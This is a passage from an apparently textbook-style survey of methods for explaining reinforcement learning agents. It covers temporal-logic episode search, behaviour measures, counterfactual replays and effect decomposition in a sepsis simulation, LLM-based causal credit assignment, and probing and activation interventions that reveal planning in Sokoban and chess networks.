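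### Searching episodes for a pattern

With HIGHLIGHTS, a designer decides what counts as interesting. A user may have a more specific question, such as how a car changes lanes in heavy traffic. *Temporal logic* gives such questions a precise form. It starts from *predicates*, facts that are true or false at each step, and combines them with operators that refer to time:

- **Eventually** (F): "F loaded" is true if the robot is loaded at the current step or some later one.
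- **Always** (G): "G loaded" is true if the robot is loaded at the current step and every later one.
- **Until** (U): "empty U loaded" is true if the robot becomes loaded at some point and is empty at every step before that.

At the first step of the corridor robot's usual trip, "F loaded" and "empty U loaded" are true, but "G loaded" is false. Engineers have long used such formulas to check that hardware and software behave correctly, and the operators can also describe several robots at once.

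*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) uses temporal logic to search recordings of an agent. An expert first chooses the predicates and writes a short function to evaluate each one. The system then records many episodes and stores which predicates are true in each frame. Users choose a starting situation, a final situation and an optional constraint from menus, so they don't have to write formulas. In a version for motorway driving, the menus allow 30,000 different queries.

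For example, a user might ask to see the car start in lane 1 behind another car and finish in lane 4, having at some point had no car in front. ASQ-IT translates these choices into

$$\text{lane1} \land \text{behind} \land F\,\neg\text{behind} \land F\,G\,\text{lane4}$$

The symbol ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The last part, "eventually always in lane 4", simply requires the car to be in lane 4 in the final frame of the clip. Suppose the recording is as follows:

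| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Behind a car? | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |

ASQ-IT converts the formula into an *automaton*, a machine that reads one frame at a time and tracks which conditions the frames have met. The automaton reads forwards and reaches the earliest possible end of a matching clip at frame 6. A reversed automaton then reads backwards from frame 6 and stops at frame 3, the first frame it reaches where a matching clip could start. The user sees frames 3 to 6, and the search continues from frame 7.

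This process reads each recording at most twice, so it is fast even for long ones. Over ten test queries, the search took about 0.2 seconds on average, and building the automaton took about 1.2 seconds.

A user can then refine the question, for instance by asking for clips in which the car stays behind another vehicle throughout. In a small user study, this helped some people find a fault that the researchers had planted in an agent.

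Users can't ask about anything the expert left out of the predicates. Each predicate is either true or false, so users also can't ask for "fairly risky" driving unless somebody sets a threshold. ASQ-IT returns only matching clips, so a user who asks for moves from lane 1 to lane 4 will see only completed moves, even if many other attempts ended in a crash. To find the success rate, the user would also need to count all the attempts.

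### Measuring a behaviour with one number

Rachum and colleagues, who proposed recurring behaviour as a target for explanation, define a *behaviour measure* as any function m that takes a policy π and returns a number. A higher number means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. They require a behaviour to consist of actions the agent tends to choose, recur in many episodes, vary in degree, and be limited to certain situations or certain aspects of the action.

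For tailgating, they suggest

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D_{\text{close}}}\big[1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\big]$$

where D_close is a fixed set of observations in which the car is close behind another. If the set contained three observations and the policy slowed down in them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the measure would be (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7)/3 = 0.4. The observations can come from recordings, but the calculation uses the policy's probabilities and not the actions it took. Nobody has to run new episodes, and a researcher can calculate how each weight in the network affects the result.

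The formula also shows how hard it is to define a behaviour well. The simulated car can slow down, speed up, do nothing or move left or right. A car that always changes lanes to get away from the vehicle in front would get the maximum tailgating score of 1. A better measure would count only the probability of staying in the lane without slowing down.

Rachum and colleagues discuss other difficulties. One policy might begin to overtake 20 metres behind a car and another at 10 metres, so a measure based only on the first distance would miss the second policy's overtaking. A policy may also act arbitrarily in observations it never encounters in practice. Overtaking takes several actions in a row, so a measure has to combine their probabilities.

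They have so far proposed a problem and outlined how three existing methods could be adapted to it, but they have not built a working explainer. Each adaptation replaces the quantity that the method explains with a behaviour measure. Besides the Shapley version, there is an adaptation of Hu and colleagues' method, which would show which training records made tailgating more likely. The third method, COUNTERPOL, would look for the smallest change to the policy that brings tailgating down to a chosen level. They did build a driving simulator, in which they defined a measure of collision-prone driving from six hand-picked situations and tracked it through training.

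### Situations that nobody recorded

Recordings can't show what an agent does in situations that never came up. If a situation arises in 1 per cent of episodes, there is a 60 per cent chance that 50 episodes, the number behind each HIGHLIGHTS summary, won't include it. Reducing that chance to below 5 per cent takes about 300 episodes. More recordings don't help with conditions that differ from those during recording, such as a longer corridor or a new type of vehicle. If an ASQ-IT search finds nothing, the agent may therefore avoid the behaviour or may not have had the opportunity. A behaviour measure can include artificial observations, but it gives only the probabilities of the agent's actions, not what would follow from them.

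Recordings also can't establish the cause of a pattern. In every recording, the corridor robot turns round in square 1, where it also picks up the parcel. It might turn because it is loaded, or because it has learned to turn at the end of the corridor. Both explanations fit every recorded step, so no summary, graph or query can distinguish them, however many episodes are recorded. Testing them requires running the robot again without the parcel.

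## Replaying an episode with one action changed

Removing the parcel tests what the robot does in general, but an investigator may want to know about one episode, such as whether yesterday's parcel would have arrived on time if the robot had acted differently at one step. Rerunning the episode with that action changed answers the question if nothing in the corridor is random. If the wheels sometimes slip, the new run may go better or worse for reasons unrelated to the changed action.

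### Keeping the luck of the run

A *structural causal model* separates chance from everything else in an episode. It writes each state and action as a fixed function of what came before and a *noise term*, a number that stands for chance:

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t), \qquad A_t = g(S_t, V_t)$$

All the randomness is in the noise terms U and V. Once we fix their values, the functions produce exactly one trajectory.

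A true *counterfactual* changes the action but keeps the noise of the original run, whereas a *fresh rollout* with the same change draws new noise. Nobody records the noise, so the investigator has to infer it. The procedure is to find noise values that could have produced the observed trajectory, hold them fixed and run the changed policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this procedure to work by Buesing and colleagues in 2019.

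Suppose the loaded robot is in square 4 with one step left before a deadline. A fast move succeeds 60 per cent of the time and a careful move 90 per cent. The robot moves fast, slips and misses the deadline. Would a careful move have worked?

Fresh rollouts give an answer of 90 per cent, but they ignore the slip, which is evidence about the floor. Let U be the grip at that moment, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A fast move needs a grip above 0.4, and a careful move needs one above 0.1. The slip shows that the grip was at most 0.4, so a careful move would have worked if it was between 0.1 and 0.4:

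$$P(\text{careful move works} \mid \text{fast move failed}) = \frac{0.4 - 0.1}{0.4} = 0.75$$

The two answers can differ for a particular run, but they agree on average over many runs. A fast move succeeds in 60% of runs. A careful move would have succeeded in all of those and in 75% of the rest, so its average success rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9, the same as for fresh rollouts. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) used this agreement to check its method in a grid world, and found that the two distributions were indistinguishable.

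Reusing a simulator's random seed does not always reproduce the same chance events. If the changed action makes the program draw one extra random number, every later draw shifts by one place, so later chance events can turn out differently.

### Graphs of what each action leads to

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, used structural causal models to explain reinforcement learning agents. Their *action influence model* is a graph of quantities in the environment. For a simplified version of StarCraft II, these include the number of barracks, the size of the army and the number of enemy units destroyed. An arrow shows that one quantity influences another, and its label gives the action this influence depends on. For example, the number of barracks affects the army's size only when the agent trains marines. A person draws the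 arrows, and regression on the agent's experience estimates how strong each influence is.

To explain an action, the method follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. For a "why not" question, it also follows them from the alternative action and reports the difference. In one example, the agent built a supply depot and the user asked why it hadn't built barracks. The agent had only one depot, and the model calculated that barracks would be the better choice with three. The explanation was that the agent needed more depots in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

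This method fills in every variable from the current state instead of replaying an episode. The noise terms therefore become irrelevant, and a lucky run and an unlucky one get the same explanation. The learned equations also describe the environment, not the policy. A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that the equations can show an action was sensible but not why the agent chose it.

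The follow-up adds a small decision tree that imitates the agent. An explanation then mentions only variables that the tree uses to predict the action and that lie on the causal chain from the action to the reward. The tree predicted the agent's next action more accurately than the equations did in all six test environments. Its accuracy was 97 per cent in StarCraft, compared with 95 per cent for the equations, and 68 per cent in a walking task, compared with 57 per cent.

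The paper also adds *opportunity chains*, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm can enable ice to form, and the ice can cause someone to slip the next day. In StarCraft, training marines enables an attack, and the attack destroys enemy buildings. A recurrent network predicts the enabled action from the agent's recent states and actions. This prediction relies on what usually comes next, so it does not test whether the attack would have been impossible without the marines.

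Somebody still has to supply a correct graph, though Saulières lists a 2023 extension that does without one and also handles continuous actions.

### Rerunning traffic

A fixed graph is harder to use in traffic, where the relevant vehicles keep changing. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, replace the graph with a simulator that can generate many possible futures for all the vehicles. In one of their examples, a car cuts in front of an autonomous car and slows down, and the autonomous car changes lanes. Their method, CEMA, explains the lane change as follows:

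1. Go back to a point before the lane change.
2. Simulate 100 possible futures. The autonomous car changes lanes in some and stays in its lane in others.
3. Compare the average rewards of these two groups to find the purpose of the lane change. Here, it reduced the time to the destination.
4. Train a simple classifier to predict the lane change from the vehicles' behaviour. The features with the most weight are the likely causes, here that the other car was slower and was braking.

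CEMA identified the same main causes when the researchers widened the road and raised the number of vehicles to 20, which produced 180 candidate features. These causes also agreed with experts' explanations in four scenarios.

CEMA redraws the random events in each simulated future, so it explains why the car tends to change lanes in such a situation. It can't establish whether this particular lane change saved time. The classifier also relies on correlations. A car that brakes in order to turn right does both in the same simulations, which makes it hard to tell which mattered more.

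*MACIE* (2025) replaces the policy of one agent in a group with a baseline, such as acting at random or doing nothing, and uses a learned causal model to simulate how the other agents respond. The choice of baseline matters a lot, because an agent may seem valuable compared with a random one but not compared with a competent substitute.

*Know your Trajectory* also uses alternative runs to check whether a trajectory it rates highly is good. In Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing upwards, every deviation from the top-rated trajectory took longer. This supports the rating, but someone investigating a failure needs to find a deviation that would have gone better.

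### Splitting the effect of one treatment

An investigator may know that a different action would have led to a better outcome, but not know how. The action could have improved the situation directly or made the agents act differently later. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the effect between these two routes.

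Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In each round, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and a simulated clinician accepts or overrides the recommendation. Treatment succeeds if the patient is alive after 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

In one recorded run, τ, treatment failed after the clinician accepted a recommendation at step 10 that included mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 0.82. This is a counterfactual probability, so it takes into account what τ shows about the noise, meaning the chance factors that affected this patient. It is not 0 or 1 because τ narrows down the noise without fixing it completely.

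If the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the *total counterfactual effect* of the alternative action a is

$$\text{TCFE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid \tau] - Y(\tau) = 0.82 - 0 = 0.82$$

However, the override would also have changed the AI's later recommendations and the clinician's later decisions. To isolate the effect of these later choices, Triantafyllou and colleagues construct a hybrid run. The patient gets ventilation at step 10, as in the record, but afterwards the AI and the clinician act as they would have if the patient had received vasopressors.

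| Run | Treatment at step 10 | Later actions | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Ventilation | As recorded | 0 |
| Hybrid | Ventilation | As after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Counterfactual | Vasopressors | As after vasopressors | 0.82 |

The difference between the hybrid and recorded runs is the *total agent-specific effect*, 0.374. It is the part of the effect that passes through later actions. The difference between the hybrid and counterfactual runs is the *reverse state-specific effect*, 0.374 − 0.82 = −0.446. "Reverse" means that the calculation starts from the counterfactual run and takes away the treatment's effect on the patient's state, while keeping the later actions. The total effect is the first quantity minus the second:

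$$0.82 = 0.374 - (-0.446)$$

About 46 per cent of the effect therefore passes through the AI and the clinician, and 54 per cent through the patient's state.

This equation always holds, because it adds and subtracts the hybrid outcome. But there is another hybrid, in which the patient gets vasopressors and all later actions stay as recorded. Suppose neither the vasopressors nor the later actions would have helped alone, but together they would have saved the patient. The whole effect would then be attributed to the patient's state using the first hybrid and to the agents using the second. So the 0.446 includes any benefit that the vasopressors and the later actions produce only in combination.

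### Dividing the two parts further

Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the 0.374 between the AI and the clinician. For each subset of agents, they let only those agents switch to their counterfactual actions, while the others repeat their recorded ones. The resulting change in outcome is that subset's payoff in the Shapley formula. Without the formula, the separate effects of the AI and the clinician often did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95 per cent.

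The AI gets the larger share in the sepsis case. The paper suggests that the clinician might bear 73.5 per cent of the blame, because a clinician can be expected to predict the patient's response but perhaps not the AI's. This implies scores of about 0.22 for the AI and 0.16 for the clinician. It seems premature to call the remaining 73.5 per cent "blame", since the calculation measures how the effect came about, not what the clinician could have foreseen at step 10.

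Dividing the other part among the patient's states requires a different method, *intrinsic causal contributions*. Let Δ be the difference in outcome between the hybrid and counterfactual runs for a given set of noise values. The score of the state at step k depends on how much the variance of Δ falls when the noise at that step becomes known:

$$\psi_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\Delta \mid \tau, U_{<k})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\Delta \mid \tau, U_{\le k})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta \mid \tau)} \times (\text{reverse state-specific effect})$$

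U₍<k₎ is all the noise before step k, and U₍≤k₎ also includes the noise at step k. For the sepsis patient, step 13 gets nearly all the credit because knowing what would have happened at that step removes almost all the remaining uncertainty.

The score measures where chance entered, so it doesn't show that the vasopressors took effect at step 13. If vasopressors always raised the patient's blood pressure at step 11, and luck at step 13 then decided whether the patient survived, step 11 would get no credit. In an environment without chance, the method can't divide the effect at all.

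A second experiment shows the same limitation. Two robots delivered objects in a grid world, following instructions from a language model. The researchers forced one robot to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the language model then sent it to a different delivery point. Only four states received credit, all at cells where the robot received a random penalty. The average penalty was the same at each cell, but their credit scores fell from first to last because the earlier penalties were more uncertain.

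Changing the language model's instruction instead of the robot's choice had the same total effect, but this time all of it passed through the agents, because an instruction can't change the environment directly. The explanation therefore depends on which of the two linked actions the investigator changes.

Across 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments, the simulated clinician's average share fell as the clinician trusted the AI more. It reached zero when the clinician never overrode a recommendation. This is a useful check that the calculation works, although zero was almost the only possible result for a clinician who never intervenes.

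### What a replay has to assume

The robot's figure of 75 per cent rests on the assumption that poor grip causes both kinds of failure. We can't check this from records, because the robot never makes a fast move and a careful move at the same moment. All the mechanisms below fit success rates of 60 and 90 per cent:

| Why moves fail | Chance that a careful move would have worked after a failed fast move |
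|---|---|
| Poor grip causes both kinds of failure | 75% |
| The two kinds of failure have unrelated causes | 90% |
| The two kinds of failure never coincide | 100% |

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) shows that the same problem arises when an action has several possible outcomes. Changing which noise values lead to which outcomes can alter the counterfactuals while leaving every probability the same, so even experiments can't distinguish between such mechanisms.

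Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume *noise monotonicity*, which means that the possible values of each variable have a fixed order and that a higher noise value never leads to a lower outcome, whatever the state and action. For the robot, this assumption gives 75 per cent. The assumption is compatible with any set of transition probabilities, so data on those probabilities can't disprove it.

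Someone also has to choose the order, because a patient's overall condition doesn't have an obvious one. The researchers repeated the sepsis experiments with five random orders and reached similar conclusions, especially about the average split. This supports the averages more than it supports the 0.374 and 0.446 for one patient. All five versions assumed monotonicity, so they didn't test what happens without it.

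The 2019 paper proposed the *Gumbel-max* model, which assumes instead that a replay may switch to a new outcome only if the changed action raised the new outcome's probability relative to the original outcome's. This assumption rules out some strange counterfactuals, but again the data can't confirm it. With only two outcomes, as in the robot's case, the model also gives 75 per cent.

A more cautious approach reports the range of answers across all compatible models. For the robot, this is 75 to 100 per cent. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that such ranges are often very wide, sometimes running from 0 to 100 per cent, and adds two assumptions to narrow them. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for uncertainty in the probabilities themselves. If the failure rate of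 careful moves is known only to be between 5 and 20 per cent, the bottom of the robot's range drops from 75 to 50 per cent. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that their method could use ranges too, although the scores might then no longer add up to the total effect.

They also assume that the noise terms are independent of each other. An unrecorded illness that affected the patient at every step would violate this assumption.

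A replay usually needs a simulator, because the changed run may reach states that never occurred in the original. It also needs each agent's policy to supply actions in those states. A simulated clinician has a policy that can be run from any state, but nobody can return a real clinician to step 10 to see what they would have done next. *WhatIf* (2026), which applies counterfactual models to robots that handle objects, notes that keeping the same circumstances in both runs makes the comparison less noisy, but that an earlier method of this kind relied on a correct causal simulator.

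*Look Back* (2026) proposes a learned model that takes the observed next state and predicts how it would have differed under another action, instead of simulating it from scratch. This can be easier to learn when most of the scene stays the same, and it doesn't require a separate model of the noise. But the model would still have to choose between answers like those in the robot's table, and ordinary recordings can't show which one is right.

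Computation limits how many replays are practical. Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of agents grows, as they do with many features. In the grid world, the language model took up over 90 per cent of the time for each replay. Anyone using replay to label failed runs of language-model agents would face the same problem.

### Asking a language model for the causes

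A language model can read a finished episode and name likely causes without replaying it. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, use this to train agents whose rewards come long after the actions that earned them. In their method, which they call an *explanatory world model*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the episode and weights the earlier events that plausibly contributed to each outcome. The training program then moves the reward back to those events in proportion to their weights, without changing the total.

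The program can repeat this step, because each cause may have causes of its own. In one episode of Crafter, the agent received a reward of 4 at the end. The program first divided it among collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. It then reassigned part of the reward to earlier actions that made these possible, such as placing a table and making a pickaxe. These are opportunity chains like those in the StarCraft work, but the language model relies on general knowledge, whereas Madumal and colleagues use a graph.

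The explanations help agents learn. In Crafter episodes of up to 1,000 steps, agents trained with the explanations earned about twice as much reward as agents trained with another method based on a language model. In WordCraft, a game about combining ingredients, agents trained with the explanations did almost as well on the harder tasks as those trained with the true recipes.

But faster learning doesn't show that the named causes were the real causes in a given episode. If placing a table usually helps an agent get stone, rewarding the agent for placing one will speed up learning even if the table made no difference in that episode. One version of the prompt includes an instruction to consider whether removing an event would make the outcome less expected, but the method doesn't remove the event in a simulator to check the model's answer.

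The method also seems to depend heavily on familiar names. In a film-recommendation task, it did worse when the researchers hid the titles. In a similar task with videos identified mainly by anonymous codes, it did worse than ordinary training on immediate rewards.

Another experiment came closer to testing an explanation. Simulated users stopped watching when recommendations became repetitive, and the explanatory world model produced a rule against recommending any video that shared a tag with one of the last five. Applying the rule raised the average return from 3.8 to 6.7. Extending it to the whole session gave 13.2, and applying the simulator's actual rule gave 15.7. The language model's explanation therefore included the right kind of cause but covered too little of the viewing history, which became clear only when the researchers acted on it.

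*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. In its system, AXIS, a language model queries a simulator about a driving episode. The model can remove a vehicle, add one, or simulate what would have happened if a vehicle had turned at a certain time. After each result, it updates its explanation and either sends another query or stops.

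The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Compared with the baselines, it raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7 per cent for every model, and accuracy in predicting a vehicle's goal by 23 per cent for four of them. But another language model judged the correctness and made the predictions, so these results don't establish that the explanations are correct. AXIS also starts each simulation from a recorded state without inferring the chance events in the original run. Its simulations can therefore show that a car would usually have braked if the vehicle in front had turned, but not that it would have braked on that occasion.

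## Finding plans and remembered information inside the network

To tell whether an agent follows a plan or only has a habit that happens to work, researchers need evidence from the network's *activations*, the numbers its units output while it processes an observation. Neither replays nor forecasts can show the difference.

### How a probe works

Suppose the corridor robot has no load sensor, so its recurrent network has to remember whether it has picked up the parcel. To find out whether the activations contain this fact, a researcher runs the robot many times, saves the list of activations g at each step and labels the step "empty" or "loaded". A *linear probe* then learns a list of weights w for each label k and computes a score:

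$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's weights until its predictions match the labels, while the robot's own network stays fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new episodes.

Researchers usually keep probes simple, because a more powerful one could compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) gives this reason for using linear probes. Even a simple probe needs a baseline, such as a probe that reads the raw observation or the activations of a network with random weights. If the baseline does just as well, the probe's success is not evidence of what the network has learned.

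A successful probe still doesn't show what the network does with the information. The corridor robot always picks up the parcel on its second step, so a probe could predict the load perfectly from a network that only counts steps. Even a network that records the load might choose its moves by counting steps instead.

Researchers can test whether the network uses this information by changing its activations, a check that *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls important. For example, a researcher can add the probe's weights for "loaded" to the network's activations when the robot is empty and in square 3. If the robot then turns right, the network probably uses information about whether it is loaded to choose its moves. But any large disturbance might change an action, so the researcher should also try adding random numbers of similar size. Two other common interventions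 are *ablation*, which sets activations to zero, and *patching*, which replaces them with activations from a different run.

### Sokoban and its agent

The most detailed research of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have an 8-by-8 playing area, four boxes and four targets.

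The agent is a *Deep Repeated ConvLSTM*, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is *model-free*, which means that its designers gave it no model for predicting the results of its moves and no procedure for searching through them. Each of its three recurrent layers has 32 *channels*, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. The network updates all three layers three times before each move, and each round of updates is a *tick*.

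Guez and colleagues found that the agent solves more levels if it gets extra ticks before its first move. This suggests that it plans, but learned rules of thumb might also benefit from more computation.

### Reading the planned moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether and from which direction the agent would later step onto it, and whether and in which direction the agent would push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label an episode's steps only after it had finished.

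The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The smallest probes took as input only the 32 numbers at one square of one layer. "Never" is correct for most squares, so a probe could get high accuracy by always predicting it. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and averaged it over the five answers.

Probes trained on the activations scored far higher than probes trained on the observation. Adding the surrounding squares to the input improved the observation probes a lot but the activation probes very little, which suggests that the network stores each planned move at the square it concerns. However, the observation probes are a fairly weak baseline, because their input covered at most nine squares, while the activations at a single square can reflect much more of the board.

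Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, which usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once from tick to tick, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. This resembles *bidirectional search*, a standard algorithm that searches from both the start and the goal until the two paths meet. In some levels, the arrows first followed an obvious but blocked route and then switched to a longer one.

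These are selected examples, but the researchers also measured the improvement over 1,000 episodes. They held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes' predictions of its later moves improved as the ticks went by.

### Redirecting the agent

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long route. In one set of levels, the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in the other it had to push a box to a target. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

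| Layer | Walking: probe weights | Walking: random weights | Pushing: probe weights | Pushing: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets. Perhaps any large disturbance on the short route can turn the agent away from it, and these levels have only one other sensible route. The gap between the columns is therefore more informative than the success rates alone. It is large in every case except pushing in layer 1, where it is about 25 percentage points.

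Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. They made the smallest change to the activations h that would raise the probe's score for a chosen answer to a set level α:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here p is the probe's list of weights for that answer. They also set the scores of the competing answers to zero, then checked whether the agent's action changed as intended.

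| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Intended change, average | Intended change, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The "best case" measure counts a success if any of the three alternative directions for a box works. The researchers added it because the interventions tended to fail when the push would have trapped the box.

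A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that the agent uses the information the probe detects. The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but interventions based on it rarely changed the action. The probe for box directions predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance, and interventions based on it often changed the push.

The results for the agent's own direction seem to contradict those of Bush and colleagues, whose walking interventions nearly always worked. A later finding probably explains the difference. The network's record of the agent's path affects the agent's moves only when it isn't pushing a box, which is the situation the walking levels tested.

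### Pacing to gain time

The trained agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its starting point without touching a box, even though each step carries a 0.1-point penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues call this *pacing* and argue that training encouraged it because it gives the network more ticks to complete its plan.

They recorded 13,702 such cycles on levels of medium difficulty, and most began in the first five steps. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was about 51 at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 at similar times outside cycles. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. The faster rise is only weak evidence, because a poor plan has more room to improve.

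The interventions are more convincing. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. Whenever the agent was about to begin a cycle, the researchers also held it still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. So in most cases the agent needed the extra time rather than the movement.

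They also retrained the agent with the option of standing still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time it spent on the two hardly changed.

The extra time matters most in levels where a greedy first move is harmful. In levels that the agent solved only after waiting six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it did not wait.

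### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of the network by hand and found that 59 of them store parts of the planned paths. For example, a high value in a "right" channel at a square means that a box will move right when it reaches that square. Some of these *path channels* cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later moves, so the network can store two plans for the same square if two boxes will pass through it at different times.

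To check this classification, the researchers erased what channels had carried over from earlier steps but let them recompute their values from the current observation. Doing this to the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 of them at random still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent.

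They then changed the channels' values to make the agent take a different action:

| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold the next action for the whole board | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box directions, using the earlier probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent direction, using the earlier probe | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This conclusion is convincing for the agent's movements, but for boxes the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The top score is unsurprising because the channels behind it feed directly into the choice of action.

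The weights between the channels show how a path forms. A *kernel* is a small grid of weights that computes the new value at each square from the old values around it. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets and start a path next to them. Others extend the path by copying activity to the next square in the same direction.

As a simplified example, take a row of seven squares with a box in square 1 and a target in square 7. The box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 6, and the "right" channel fills in from both ends:

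| Round | Squares where "right" is active |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 6 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Extending the path only from the box would take five rounds instead of two.

Turning works similarly, through kernels that pass activity from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights, so a path mostly turns when it can't continue straight ahead. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that stop a path from growing through them. If a path reaches a dead end, the same kernels carry the negative values back along it, erasing the last part and letting another route take over.

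If two routes leave a square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains. To confirm this, the researchers set the suppressing weights to zero in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the path-extending kernels by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer walls). They also trained four other networks from different random starting points and found the same kinds of kernels in all four.

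Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 paper defines search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the network does this, though they had low confidence in that conclusion. The 2025 paper shows routes competing, but the strength of a route's activity doesn't measure its reward. Longer routes lose more points, yet their activity isn't weaker. Shorter routes tend to win because they connect sooner.

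The 2025 paper nevertheless describes the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. This description relies on treating the path channels as something like a value function. The experiments more directly support the narrower claim that the network stores future moves, revises them and then acts on them.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move. It has 109 million parameters, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban agent, but it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which helps researchers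 decide where to look.

They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight, Black takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on the third move, counting each side's turn separately. If the network looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on the square where the rook will land.

To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that changed the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original position and patched in the activations of one square from the altered position. Patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle from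 any other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55.

They also found an attention head, one of the network's 360 units for passing information between squares, that links the third move to the first. Setting one attention weight in this head to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a random network.

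This is strong evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, but Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to require it. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they tested only one line of play. The results were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

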